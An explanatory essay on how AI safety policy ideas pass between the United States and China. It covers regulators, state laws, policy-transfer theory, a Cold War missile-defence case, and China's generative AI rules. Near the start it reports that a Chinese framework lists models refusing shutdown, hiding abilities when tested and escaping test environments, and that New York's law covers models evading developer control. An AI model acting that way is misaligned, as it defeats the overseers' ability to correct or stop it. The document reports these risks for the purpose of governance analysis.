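# How AI safety governance ideas move between the United States and China

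## Who makes AI safety policy in the United States and China?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards, tests and company promises meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, make theirs through very different institutions, and their governments treat each other as rivals. Even so, officials, scientists and companies in each country read what the other publishes, and an idea that first appears in one country often appears later in the other. Sometimes the second country copied it, and sometimes both reached it separately or took it from a common source.

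Two texts from the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether one country took an AI safety idea from the other. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a catalog of AI risks and remedies from a Chinese standards committee, came out on September 14. It describes models that refuse a shutdown order, hide their abilities when they detect a test, or break out of an isolated test environment into outside systems. Eight weeks later, New York State opened registration under its RAISE Act, a law for the largest AI developers. As Bot Mutiny reported in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model that contributes to mass casualties by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Both the Chinese committee and the New York legislature treat loss of control as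 a risk to plan for. The Chinese drafters credit their examples to unnamed "industry reports." They may have had American reports in mind, or people in both countries may have seen the same kinds of models misbehave.

### China: a regulator, its committees and its advisers

China's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose original job is controlling online content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 map of both countries' bureaucracies, instead places it under a party body called the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and lists the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, as also a deputy head of the propaganda department. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff and one of the party's top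 leaders, sits on the commission. Another top leader, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world; the ideology of Xi and the party; debate among scholars, journalists and companies; and the bureaucracy. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, but Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two. Xi had said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and had left the details to others. Top leaders have paid more attention to AI since Sheehan's paper. In July 2026, Xi attended the country's biggest AI conference for the first time, according to the newsletter archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

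The CAC has coordinated AI rulemaking within the bureaucracy. It drafts the rules, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, then brings in those ministries as co-signatories. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and issued early principles on AI ethics, but it did not sign the first targeted rules on algorithms. Neither ministry simply follows the CAC. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued their own measures on ethics review, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

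Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote the new framework under CAC guidance, with two specialist cyberspace bodies, research institutes and companies. Its AI safety working group is large. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) counted over 350 representatives from more than 200 organizations at a meeting in May, with 16 proposed national standards under consideration.

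The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under MIIT, advises on policy and tests AI models. It launched a safety benchmark for AI models in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the benchmark has succeeded partly because CAICT gets companies to take part through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA).

Universities also influence policy. Xue Lan, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry has little technical staff of its own, so it relies heavily on the institute. Several of these institutions, along with state-backed laboratories, belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that does no testing itself.

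### The United States: many offices and no owner

No American agency has a role like the CAC's. The president sets federal direction through executive orders, and several White House offices compete to carry them out. The technical knowledge is lower down, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally the US AI Safety Institute. Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models.

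CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The White House pushed out the first in April, after four days, because of a previous job at Anthropic. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director would fill in. The center has also stopped publishing its test results. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Congress could make the center more secure by writing it into law. A House committee advanced a bill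 to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

That leaves much to the developers, who write their own frontier safety frameworks and run most of the tests. The frameworks state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" seems too strong, given CAISI's agreements and the nuclear-risk tests that Energy Department laboratories have run on Anthropic's models since 2024, but little of that government work is public.

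Think tanks have no formal power, but they draft proposals and lend staff to expert panels. The Carnegie Endowment and Asia Society also study Chinese institutions closely and explain them to American readers.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

China's national government has issued binding rules on particular uses of AI since 2021, beginning with recommendation algorithms and later covering synthetic media, generative AI services and, in 2026, AI companions. Under the CAC's filing and registration system, a company must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced preparations for one in 2023, but lawmakers instead added an AI clause to the existing Cybersecurity Law, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The clause created no new duties for developers. Scholars were still circulating draft AI laws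 in October 2026.

China also makes AI safety policy through standards and guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law and maintained its influence through TC260's annual framework. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Firms that need the CAC's clearance have good reason to follow it, so voluntary guidance probably carries more weight in China than in the United States.

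In the United States, by contrast, companies' cooperation with the federal government on safety is mostly voluntary. CAISI cannot block a release, the review process in a June 2026 executive order is optional, and in September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact without explaining how the government would monitor it. The main exception is export control, which the Commerce Department used in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from using an Anthropic model.

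The binding American safety rules come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share a pattern of transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027.

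New York's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the very largest. Their developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The public will not see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules. These disclosure duties differ in kind from the CAC's power to decide whether a service may launch.

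### Knowledge in one place, power in another

Asia Society's analysis centers on what it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, expertise in testing AI models and the power to act on the results tend to belong to different institutions. CAISI can measure what a model does but has no authority over its release. The National Security Agency and other security bodies have far more influence but were not designed around model testing. In China, the CAC can delay a product, but much of the evaluation expertise is at CAICT and state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

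Independent evidence also suggests that regulators can lack expertise and staff. Sheehan recounts that when CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, the companies had to use metaphors and simplified language. In New York, the state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time hire a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, as Spangler (2026) reported in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a dedicated enforcement team the state has added since. Regulators also learn on the job, and the CAC has now had several years of filings to learn from.

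Asia Society concludes that diplomatic talks will struggle when neither side can send people who have both skill and a mandate. This gap also affects how ideas move, because an official who cannot evaluate a model has to get concepts such as "loss of control" from someone who can. Sheehan found that provisions in Chinese rules often trace back to academics and think tanks. Many of these experts collaborate across borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from both Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report on AI risk that the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for a conference that the CAC organizes. By contrast, according to Asia Society, American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international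 meetings that both attended, which leaves the American side of these exchanges largely to people outside government.

### What counts as a risk

"AI safety" covers several kinds of risk, and the United States and China define its scope differently. Content and social harms include false or discriminatory output, addiction and lost jobs. Misuse means using a model to do damage, such as attacking a computer network or designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons or command systems pushes a crisis toward war. On this last risk, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) records that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

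New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers misuse and loss of control but not ordinary content harms. Chinese documents cover much more, partly because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security." TC260's framework addresses illegal output, cyberattacks and loss of control over models. It also lists foreign export controls as a risk, because they can cut off China's supply of chips. In China, AI safety also includes political censorship, and China Media Project warns people who seek common ground not to overlook this. A Chinese text with "AI safety" in its title may therefore have little to do with what an American researcher means by the phrase, so matching titles are poor evidence that an idea has moved between the countries.

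### The routes between the two countries

Ideas about AI safety can pass between the United States and China through:

- regulation, when drafters study foreign laws
- scientific networks, including joint papers and international reports
- standards documents
- company commitments and model testing
- unofficial dialogues, either Track II (experts and former officials only) or Track 1.5 (private experts together with serving officials)
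- official talks between the governments, or Track I
- translation

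## How can one show that a policy idea has crossed a border?

An open route between two countries shows only that an idea could have crossed; to show that it did, one needs a clear definition of borrowing and evidence that would look different if nobody had borrowed. Political scientists have worked on both problems since the 1960s, at first by tracing how laws spread among American states and cities.

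Researchers use three overlapping terms. Policy transfer occurs when people in one political system use knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from another. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy among governments in which one government's choice affects the choices of others. Convergence is growing similarity between policies, whether or not either side borrowed. Gilardi (2016) notes that convergence can give researchers a reason to look for diffusion, but the two are different.

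### Lesson-drawing and policy transfer

In *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, Rose (1991) asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a program that works in one place can transfer to another. In Rose's account, officials normally look for new knowledge only when they become dissatisfied with what they have. They look to places they feel close to, whether or not those places are nearby. Links between experts, dependence on another government and the authority of international institutions also influence where they look. Officials first scan programs in force elsewhere, and finally forecast what such a program would do at home. If the forecast is bad, they don't adopt the program, though they have still learned from it.

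In Rose's account, officials choose freely what to borrow. Building on their 1996 article, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) widened the subject in *Learning from abroad* to include borrowing under pressure. They ask why people borrow, who takes part, what is borrowed and from where, how much of it the borrower keeps, what helps or hinders the process, and how borrowing relates to a policy's success or failure.

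Their answer to "what moves" covers goals, the content of policies, instruments, whole programs, institutions, ideologies and attitudes, and negative lessons. A country that studies a foreign mistake and avoids it has used foreign knowledge, but its policy will not resemble the foreign one, so a search for similar policies will miss the case.

Policy borrowing varies in degree. Stone (2003) summarizes the 1996 version of this scale as running from straightforward copying through emulation and various mixtures to inspiration. A government that copies adopts a foreign law or technique more or less whole. One that emulates takes the idea behind a program and works out the details itself. A mixture draws on several foreign models. With inspiration, a foreign example prompts a change whose result may look little like the original. Borrowing gets harder to prove along this scale because the borrower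 keeps less that an outsider could recognize.

Dolowitz and Marsh place cases of policy transfer on a line from voluntary to coerced. At the voluntary end, officials search freely for policies to borrow, usually with limited time and information. Further along, a government chooses to borrow but feels pressure to do so, perhaps because it wants other governments to accept it. Next come treaty obligations and loan conditions, and at the far end one state imposes a policy on another. Neither the United States nor China can dictate the other's domestic rules, so most borrowing between them should fall toward the voluntary end, although rivalry may make a government feel that it has to keep up.

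Dolowitz and Marsh describe three ways a borrowed policy can fail. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its home country. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out something that made the policy work there, and inappropriate if the borrower ignores economic, political or social differences between the two countries. Such failures can be evidence of borrowing, because a rule that makes sense only alongside a foreign court or agency, and does nothing in the country that adopted it, is hard to explain any other way.

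### Why one government follows another

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested four explanations for why policies spread, using the antismoking laws of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities may learn from the results of a policy elsewhere. They may compete, as when a town hesitates to ban smoking in restaurants because diners could drive to the next town. They may imitate a city they admire. Or a higher government may coerce them, which in this study meant a state law that covered the city or barred it from passing its own.

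Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. Shipan and Volden say that a learner looks at the action and its consequences, while an imitator looks at the actor. A child who avoids a stove after seeing another child burned by it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

Shipan and Volden measured each mechanism differently. For learning, they used the share of the state's population already living under the same kind of local restriction. For competition, they added up the population of cities within ten miles that had no such law and divided it by the city's own population. If neither a town nor a neighboring city five times its size has a law, the town scores 5.0 and the city scores 0.2, which reflects that the town has far more business to lose. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city in the state had already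 acted. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities learned more readily and imitated less.

Shipan and Volden acknowledge a weakness in their learning measure, which counts opportunities to learn but does not show whether any city learned. They argue in its defense that antismoking laws worked and that cities rarely repealed them, so a city that looked at its neighbors would have seen a success. That defense does not apply to a policy too new to have a track record.

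A larger obstacle is that the method needs hundreds of governments making the same choice over many years. Two countries and a handful of policies are too few for a regression, so a researcher has to trace each case through its documents and the people involved. Even then, as Aydin notes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, it is often hard to tell whether a government was pressured into adopting a foreign model, copied it without thinking, or learned from it.

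### Experts who carry ideas, and locals who rebuild them

Governments learn through particular people. The best-known account of them is *Introduction* (Haas 1992), which opens a journal issue on epistemic communities. Haas defines these as networks of experts whom governments consult and who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a set of practices aimed at solving the problem. A profession such as economics usually fails this definition, because its members can agree on methods while disagreeing about values and causes.

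The mechanism starts when officials face a technical problem whose consequences they cannot estimate and ask specialists to describe it. The description affects what the officials take their country's interests to be. If members of the network then obtain posts in ministries, advisory bodies or international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Haas expected such experts to matter most where officials had no settled opinions and were regulating something for the first time. He also thought that the distribution of power among states limited any network's influence.

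In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and relied on single cases. Single cases can mislead, because a researcher who picks one influential network will find influence and learn little about the networks that nobody listened to.

Experts in the receiving country adapt foreign ideas as well as relay them. In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya studied how Southeast Asian governments dealt with foreign ideas about security, and argued that local actors reconstruct such ideas to fit their existing beliefs and identity. Acharya calls this localization and considers it more common than wholesale acceptance or rejection. The region's governments adapted the European idea that rivals should seek security together and built a regional forum on it, but they resisted a proposal to loosen their rule against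 interfering in one another's affairs. On this view, a successful transfer normally changes the idea, so differences between the foreign original and the local version are not evidence against borrowing.

### Similar policies without borrowing

In the late 1880s the statistician Francis Galton heard the anthropologist Edward Tylor present a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently, since some might have taken them from a neighbor or a common ancestor. Researchers who study diffusion still call this Galton's problem, and they also face the reverse problem, since two countries with similar policies may have developed them independently.

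Suppose that country A passes a rule and country B passes a similar one a year later. B may have borrowed from A. Both may have reacted to the same accident or the same new technology. Both may have taken the rule from a third source, such as Britain, the European Union or an international body they both belong to. Or drafters in A may have picked up the idea from an earlier discussion in B, in which case the order of the two rules is misleading. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, and in all but the first of these cases B's choice did not depend on A's. A claim of diffusion, such as the one analysts make about the founding of CnAISDA, therefore needs evidence that one choice affected the other.

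Shared sources are the hardest of these to rule out because they leave nearly the same traces as direct borrowing. The two texts match, the dates fall in a plausible order, and the drafters read foreign documents, even though both countries took the idea from a common source. Common conditions are somewhat easier to rule out. Shipan and Volden included seven characteristics of each city because they could not otherwise have told whether neighbors influenced one another or merely had similar politics and economies. In a study of two countries, the nearest substitute is to look at what a third country did under the same conditions but without the contact.

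### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The later policy cannot have caused the earlier one | Whether the earlier policy had any effect on the later one |
| Textual overlap | Two texts probably have a common ancestor, if the shared wording is long, odd or mistaken | Which text came first, and whether both drew on a third |
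| Citation | The drafters knew of the foreign text | Whether it changed their decision or lent authority to one they had already made |
| A traceable person or meeting | The idea had a way in | Whether anyone with power listened |
| Testimony | Motives and conversations that no document records | Whether memory or self-interest has improved the story |
| Exclusion of rival explanations | The contact made a difference to the outcome | Whether the researcher has thought of every rival |

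The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if borrowing happened than if it did not. In the usual notation, with *E* for the evidence, *B* for borrowing and *R* for a rival explanation:

odds of *B* over *R* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | *B*) / P(*E* | *R*)

If two laws contain the same long clause with the same drafting error, the overlap is very strong evidence for borrowing over coincidence, because coincidence would almost never produce it. But the overlap doesn't help distinguish borrowing from a common source. If both drafters had copied an international model text containing the error, the match would be about as likely as if one had copied the other. Anyone who claims borrowing therefore needs to specify which alternative explanation the evidence counts against.

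The absence of a citation counts against borrowing only where drafters would normally have cited a source, and governments seldom acknowledge borrowing from a rival. Overlap is also harder to detect across languages because translation doesn't preserve exact wording. But structural features can survive translation, such as the order of a list, an unusual grouping of categories, or a numerical threshold that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently.

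Haas calls the techniques for showing an expert network's influence straightforward but painstaking, and few studies use all of them. The researcher identifies the members, establishes what they believed from their early publications, speeches and testimony, traces what they did, and shows their effect on decision-makers at particular moments. The researcher also looks for credible outcomes that the experts' influence prevented, and for other explanations of the decision. Finally, Haas wants researchers to compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity.

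### The argument against missile defense

One Cold War case has enough surviving evidence to apply these tests. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing antiballistic missiles (ABMs), meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A number of American scientists concluded that a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would respond to ABMs by building more missiles. This was not obvious to most people, who thought a defensive weapon sounded harmless. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each of them to two small defensive sites.

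Adler (1992) traces the treaty to this argument. In Adler's account, a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control at home, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studied the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both blocs. He concluded that movements across the Cold War divide at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened moderate responses over hard-line ones.

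The timing is consistent with the idea having moved from the United States to the Soviet Union. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), by a physicist who later took part in such contacts, dates the American scientists' proposal for a treaty to conversations with Soviet colleagues in 1964. Three years later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defenses when President Johnson and the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for them at a summit in New Jersey. By 1972 Moscow had accepted them. The eight-year delay, with a refusal in the middle, could reflect slow learning or a change in Soviet circumstances, but it does not look like imitation.

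The meetings are also well documented. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing missile defense and related matters since 1957, when the first Pugwash conference brought them together, and von Hippel singles out two high-level Soviet scientists, one of them the physicist Lev Artsimovich. This establishes access but is weaker evidence of influence, because officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book in Physics Today.

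Soviet scientists left unusually direct testimony that American colleagues had influenced them. In the 1980s, a group within the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Federation of American Scientists about missile defense. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the group recalled that American physicists had played key roles in the late 1960s in convincing senior Soviet physicists that such defenses were futile and would feed an arms race. People seldom volunteer that their rivals taught them something. But the group was writing over a decade after the events, to American colleagues whose support it probably wanted, so it had a reason to be generous.

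The argument in that letter has the same two parts, futility and an arms race, as the one von Hippel reports the Americans making in 1964. This similarity is weak textual evidence of borrowing, because any good physicist could discover alone why decoys and other cheap countermeasures work, and Soviet engineers trying to build a defense around Moscow had every opportunity to do so.

In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet side of Pugwash, drafted a report to the Academy's leadership on the movement's first fifteen years. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty, the partial test ban, the nonproliferation treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and two other agreements. The report shows that a senior Soviet participant claimed influence at home, where the claim could have been awkward. But he was reporting on his own movement, and a list of six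 agreements in fifteen years suggests that his standard for a contribution was not strict.

The main objection is that Soviet interests are enough to explain the treaty, without any influence from American scientists. The missile defense system around Moscow was expensive and not very good. In 1969 Congress funded an American system, Safeguard, and the Soviet leadership had an obvious reason to stop a race it might lose. McNamara had also put the argument to Kosygin in person, so even if American reasoning persuaded the Soviet leaders, they may have taken it from the American government rather than from their own physicists.

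It is hard to explain the Soviet decision to give up missile defense by interests alone, because whether it served Soviet interests depended on whether missile defense could work, and the scientists were advising on that question. Haas's point about uncertainty is that leaders often work out what they want from what experts tell them. Still, the cost of the Moscow system and the fear of American technology would have mattered whatever the scientists advised. Many of the same American scientists also wanted to ban missiles with multiple warheads, but the 1972 agreements did not ban them, so access and a good argument were not enough by themselves.

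*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as equally likely that hearing the scientists' concerns was important to Soviet leaders' decision to accept limits and that they would have accepted them anyway. In a later comment, its author doubted that the Pugwash discussions were necessary for the treaty, since hard bargaining might have led to something similar.

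The strength of the evidence differs by step. There is good evidence that the argument passed from American to Soviet scientists. The evidence that Soviet scientists influenced their leaders is thinner and depends heavily on Evangelista's archival research and interviews. That the treaty would have failed without them is a guess. People who write about expert dialogue often treat these steps as one, and then mistake proof of the first for proof of the last.

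### Does anything really get sent?

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubted that theories of policy transfer describe anything distinctive. They asked whether lesson-drawing and transfer can be separated from ordinary policymaking, why they would occur instead of it, and what difference they make. Any competent official looks at how others have handled a problem. If inspiration counts as transfer, and transfer may be voluntary, forced or anything in between, it is hard to name a policy that the theory would exclude. A researcher can report a close match as copying and a loose one as inspiration. Researchers can guard against this only by saying in advance what would count as no transfer, such as a complete domestic draft that predates any contact.

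Another complaint is that "transfer" implies one sender and one receiver. This poorly describes the missile-defense case. American scientists were arguing against ABM systems while their own government was building one, so the United States was not sending a single message. Adler describes even the arms control experts as a collection of factions that shared some common ground against common rivals.

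Later research has partly met this complaint. Benson and Jordan (2011), in *What have we learned from policy transfer research?*, found that the field had moved well beyond its narrow, state-centered beginnings. Some scholars now prefer the term "policy translation", meaning that everyone who handles an idea alters it. Stone, in *Transfer and translation of policy* (2012), adds that ideas and information pass through networks quickly and often, but much more rarely become part of how a country governs itself. So a foreign concept in a speech or an expert report is weak evidence that policy has moved.

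An idea crossing a border is more like a text being translated than a parcel being delivered, but this view makes claims of influence even harder to disprove. If an idea may change at every step, almost any later policy could be a translation of almost any earlier one. Researchers can address this by looking for the specific steps, such as someone reading a document, choosing a translation for a term, or deleting a clause. Drafts or participants can often confirm these steps. If researchers find none, they have no good reason to prefer translation to independent invention as the explanation.

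## Did China's generative AI rules borrow from abroad?

The development of China's generative AI rules is well documented. Each set of rules cites earlier ones it relies on, and the CAC published drafts that anyone can compare with the final texts. Most of this evidence points to older Chinese rules and Chinese scandals as the sources. Foreign ideas mainly influenced how Chinese journalists and analysts first understood deepfakes, and ChatGPT, a foreign product, largely explains the timing of the rules.

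### From news feeds to chatbots

| Rules | Dates | Main duties of a provider | Tools taken from earlier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Draft August 2021, in force March 1, 2022 | Let users switch recommendations off, promote approved content, protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, file in a new registry | Security assessment |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | Draft January 2022, in force January 10, 2023 | Watermark synthetic content, review prompts and outputs, remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Registry, security assessment, labels |
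| Interim measures on generative AI | Draft April 2023, in force August 15, 2023 | Use lawful training data, prevent banned and discriminatory output, stop and report illegal content | Registry, security assessment, labels |
| TC260 safety requirements | Draft October 2023, released February 29, 2024 | Screen training data and test the model against fixed pass marks | Turned the security assessment into a test |
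| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Issued April 2025, in force November 1, 2025 | Much the same test, with more detail | The 2024 requirements |

The algorithm rules began as an attempt to control news feeds, and they do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The most important thing they produced was the algorithm registry. According to Stanford's DigiChina translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the registry covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", that is, services that could sway opinion or move people to act. Providers must file basic facts and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch, and must also carry out a security assessment under existing state rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, thinks the self-assessment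 reports probably follow a 2018 CAC document on internet services.

The deep synthesis rules kept both tools and extended filing to companies that supply the underlying technology. They also built on a labeling duty the CAC introduced in 2019 for false audio and video made with deep learning. All synthetic content must now carry a digital watermark, and anything that might mislead the public must also carry a visible label.

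The interim measures adopted labeling and filing requirements from China's earlier rules by reference. In AGORA's English text of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 12 requires labels under the deep synthesis rules, and Article 17 requires filing under the algorithm rules. The measures went further than either set of rules on training data and made the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content. Zou and Zhang, who work on law and communication in Sydney and Beijing, read the measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

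The generative AI rules also changed what filing meant. Under the algorithm rules, companies filed a notice after launch. The April 2023 draft on generative AI required an assessment and a filing before a service opened to the public. The final text left out "before," but according to Sheehan, officials did not accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. That made the registry work more like a licensing system. TC260 wrote down what companies needed to do to satisfy the officials. Its first draft, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), came out that October.

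### The test before release

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, gives the finished version. The company can run the test itself or hire an outside assessor. In outline:

1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterward. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy," it may not use the source.
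2. People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.
3. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others.
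4. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. People judge the answers, and at least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks. The company repeats the check with keyword software and with an automatic classifier, at the same pass mark.
5. It writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. From samples of at least 300, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second.
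6. Senior managers sign the report, and the company submits it with its filing.

The second half of step 5 keeps a company from passing with a model that avoids sensitive subjects. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs."

The 90 percent mark is hard to interpret because companies write their own questions and can pass by writing easy ones. It also combines all the risks into one score. If 50 of 2,000 questions concerned inciting subversion, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that filing, so approval probably depends on more than the formal threshold.

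TC260's 31 risks clearly derive from a Chinese source, Article 4 of the interim measures. The article's five clauses cover socialist values, discrimination, commercial conduct, other people's rights, and the accuracy and reliability of services, and TC260's five groups of risks follow the same order. Both documents also list the grounds of discrimination in the same order, ending with health, which the CAC added between April and July 2023. A common foreign source would not explain why TC260's list matches such a recent Chinese revision.

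The current standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the 31 risks and the pass marks. Most of the method has moved to an appendix "for reference," but the 90 percent requirement is in the main text. The drafters added checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device. They removed a requirement to build only on foundation models already filed with the regulator. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafting organizations. CSET doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

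### Where the clauses came from

Sheehan starts with a finished rule, breaks it into terms and clauses, and traces each one back through the "policy funnel" of events, ideology, debate and bureaucracy. The evidence comes from state media, company reports and conversations with people who advised the drafters. The CAC may consult over a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. Because most drafting happens in private, the method is better for finding when an idea first appeared in public than when an official adopted it.

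The algorithm rules go back to a dispute over the news app Toutiao, which used software to choose the stories it featured. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for such choices. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company, ByteDance, rejected the suggestion that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that month that an era of algorithms needed editors even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

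None of this required a foreign example. A Chinese commentary on the finished rules, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, translated by CSIS, presents the right to switch recommendations off as a global precedent. Sheehan found no sign that this right came from a foreign proposal.

Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that a magazine article had prompted the clause protecting workers. The article, published in *Renwu* in September 2020, described delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm, and it went viral. Sheehan treats the clause in one place as an addition to the August 2021 draft and in another as part of it. DigiChina's list of changes between the draft and the final version does not mention the clause, which suggests that the draft already contained it. The magazine relied on Chinese sociologists, who often cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver. This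 foreign link is remote, and public anger at the delivery companies is enough to explain the clause.

American influence is much easier to see in the early Chinese discussion of deepfakes. The first state-media article on the subject, in August 2018, reported on a US military research project for detecting fake videos. In February 2019 someone put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television drama, and the video spread across the Chinese internet. *Beijing Youth Daily* covered it using an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works. Sheehan found that almost every early state-media article on deepfakes cited American research.

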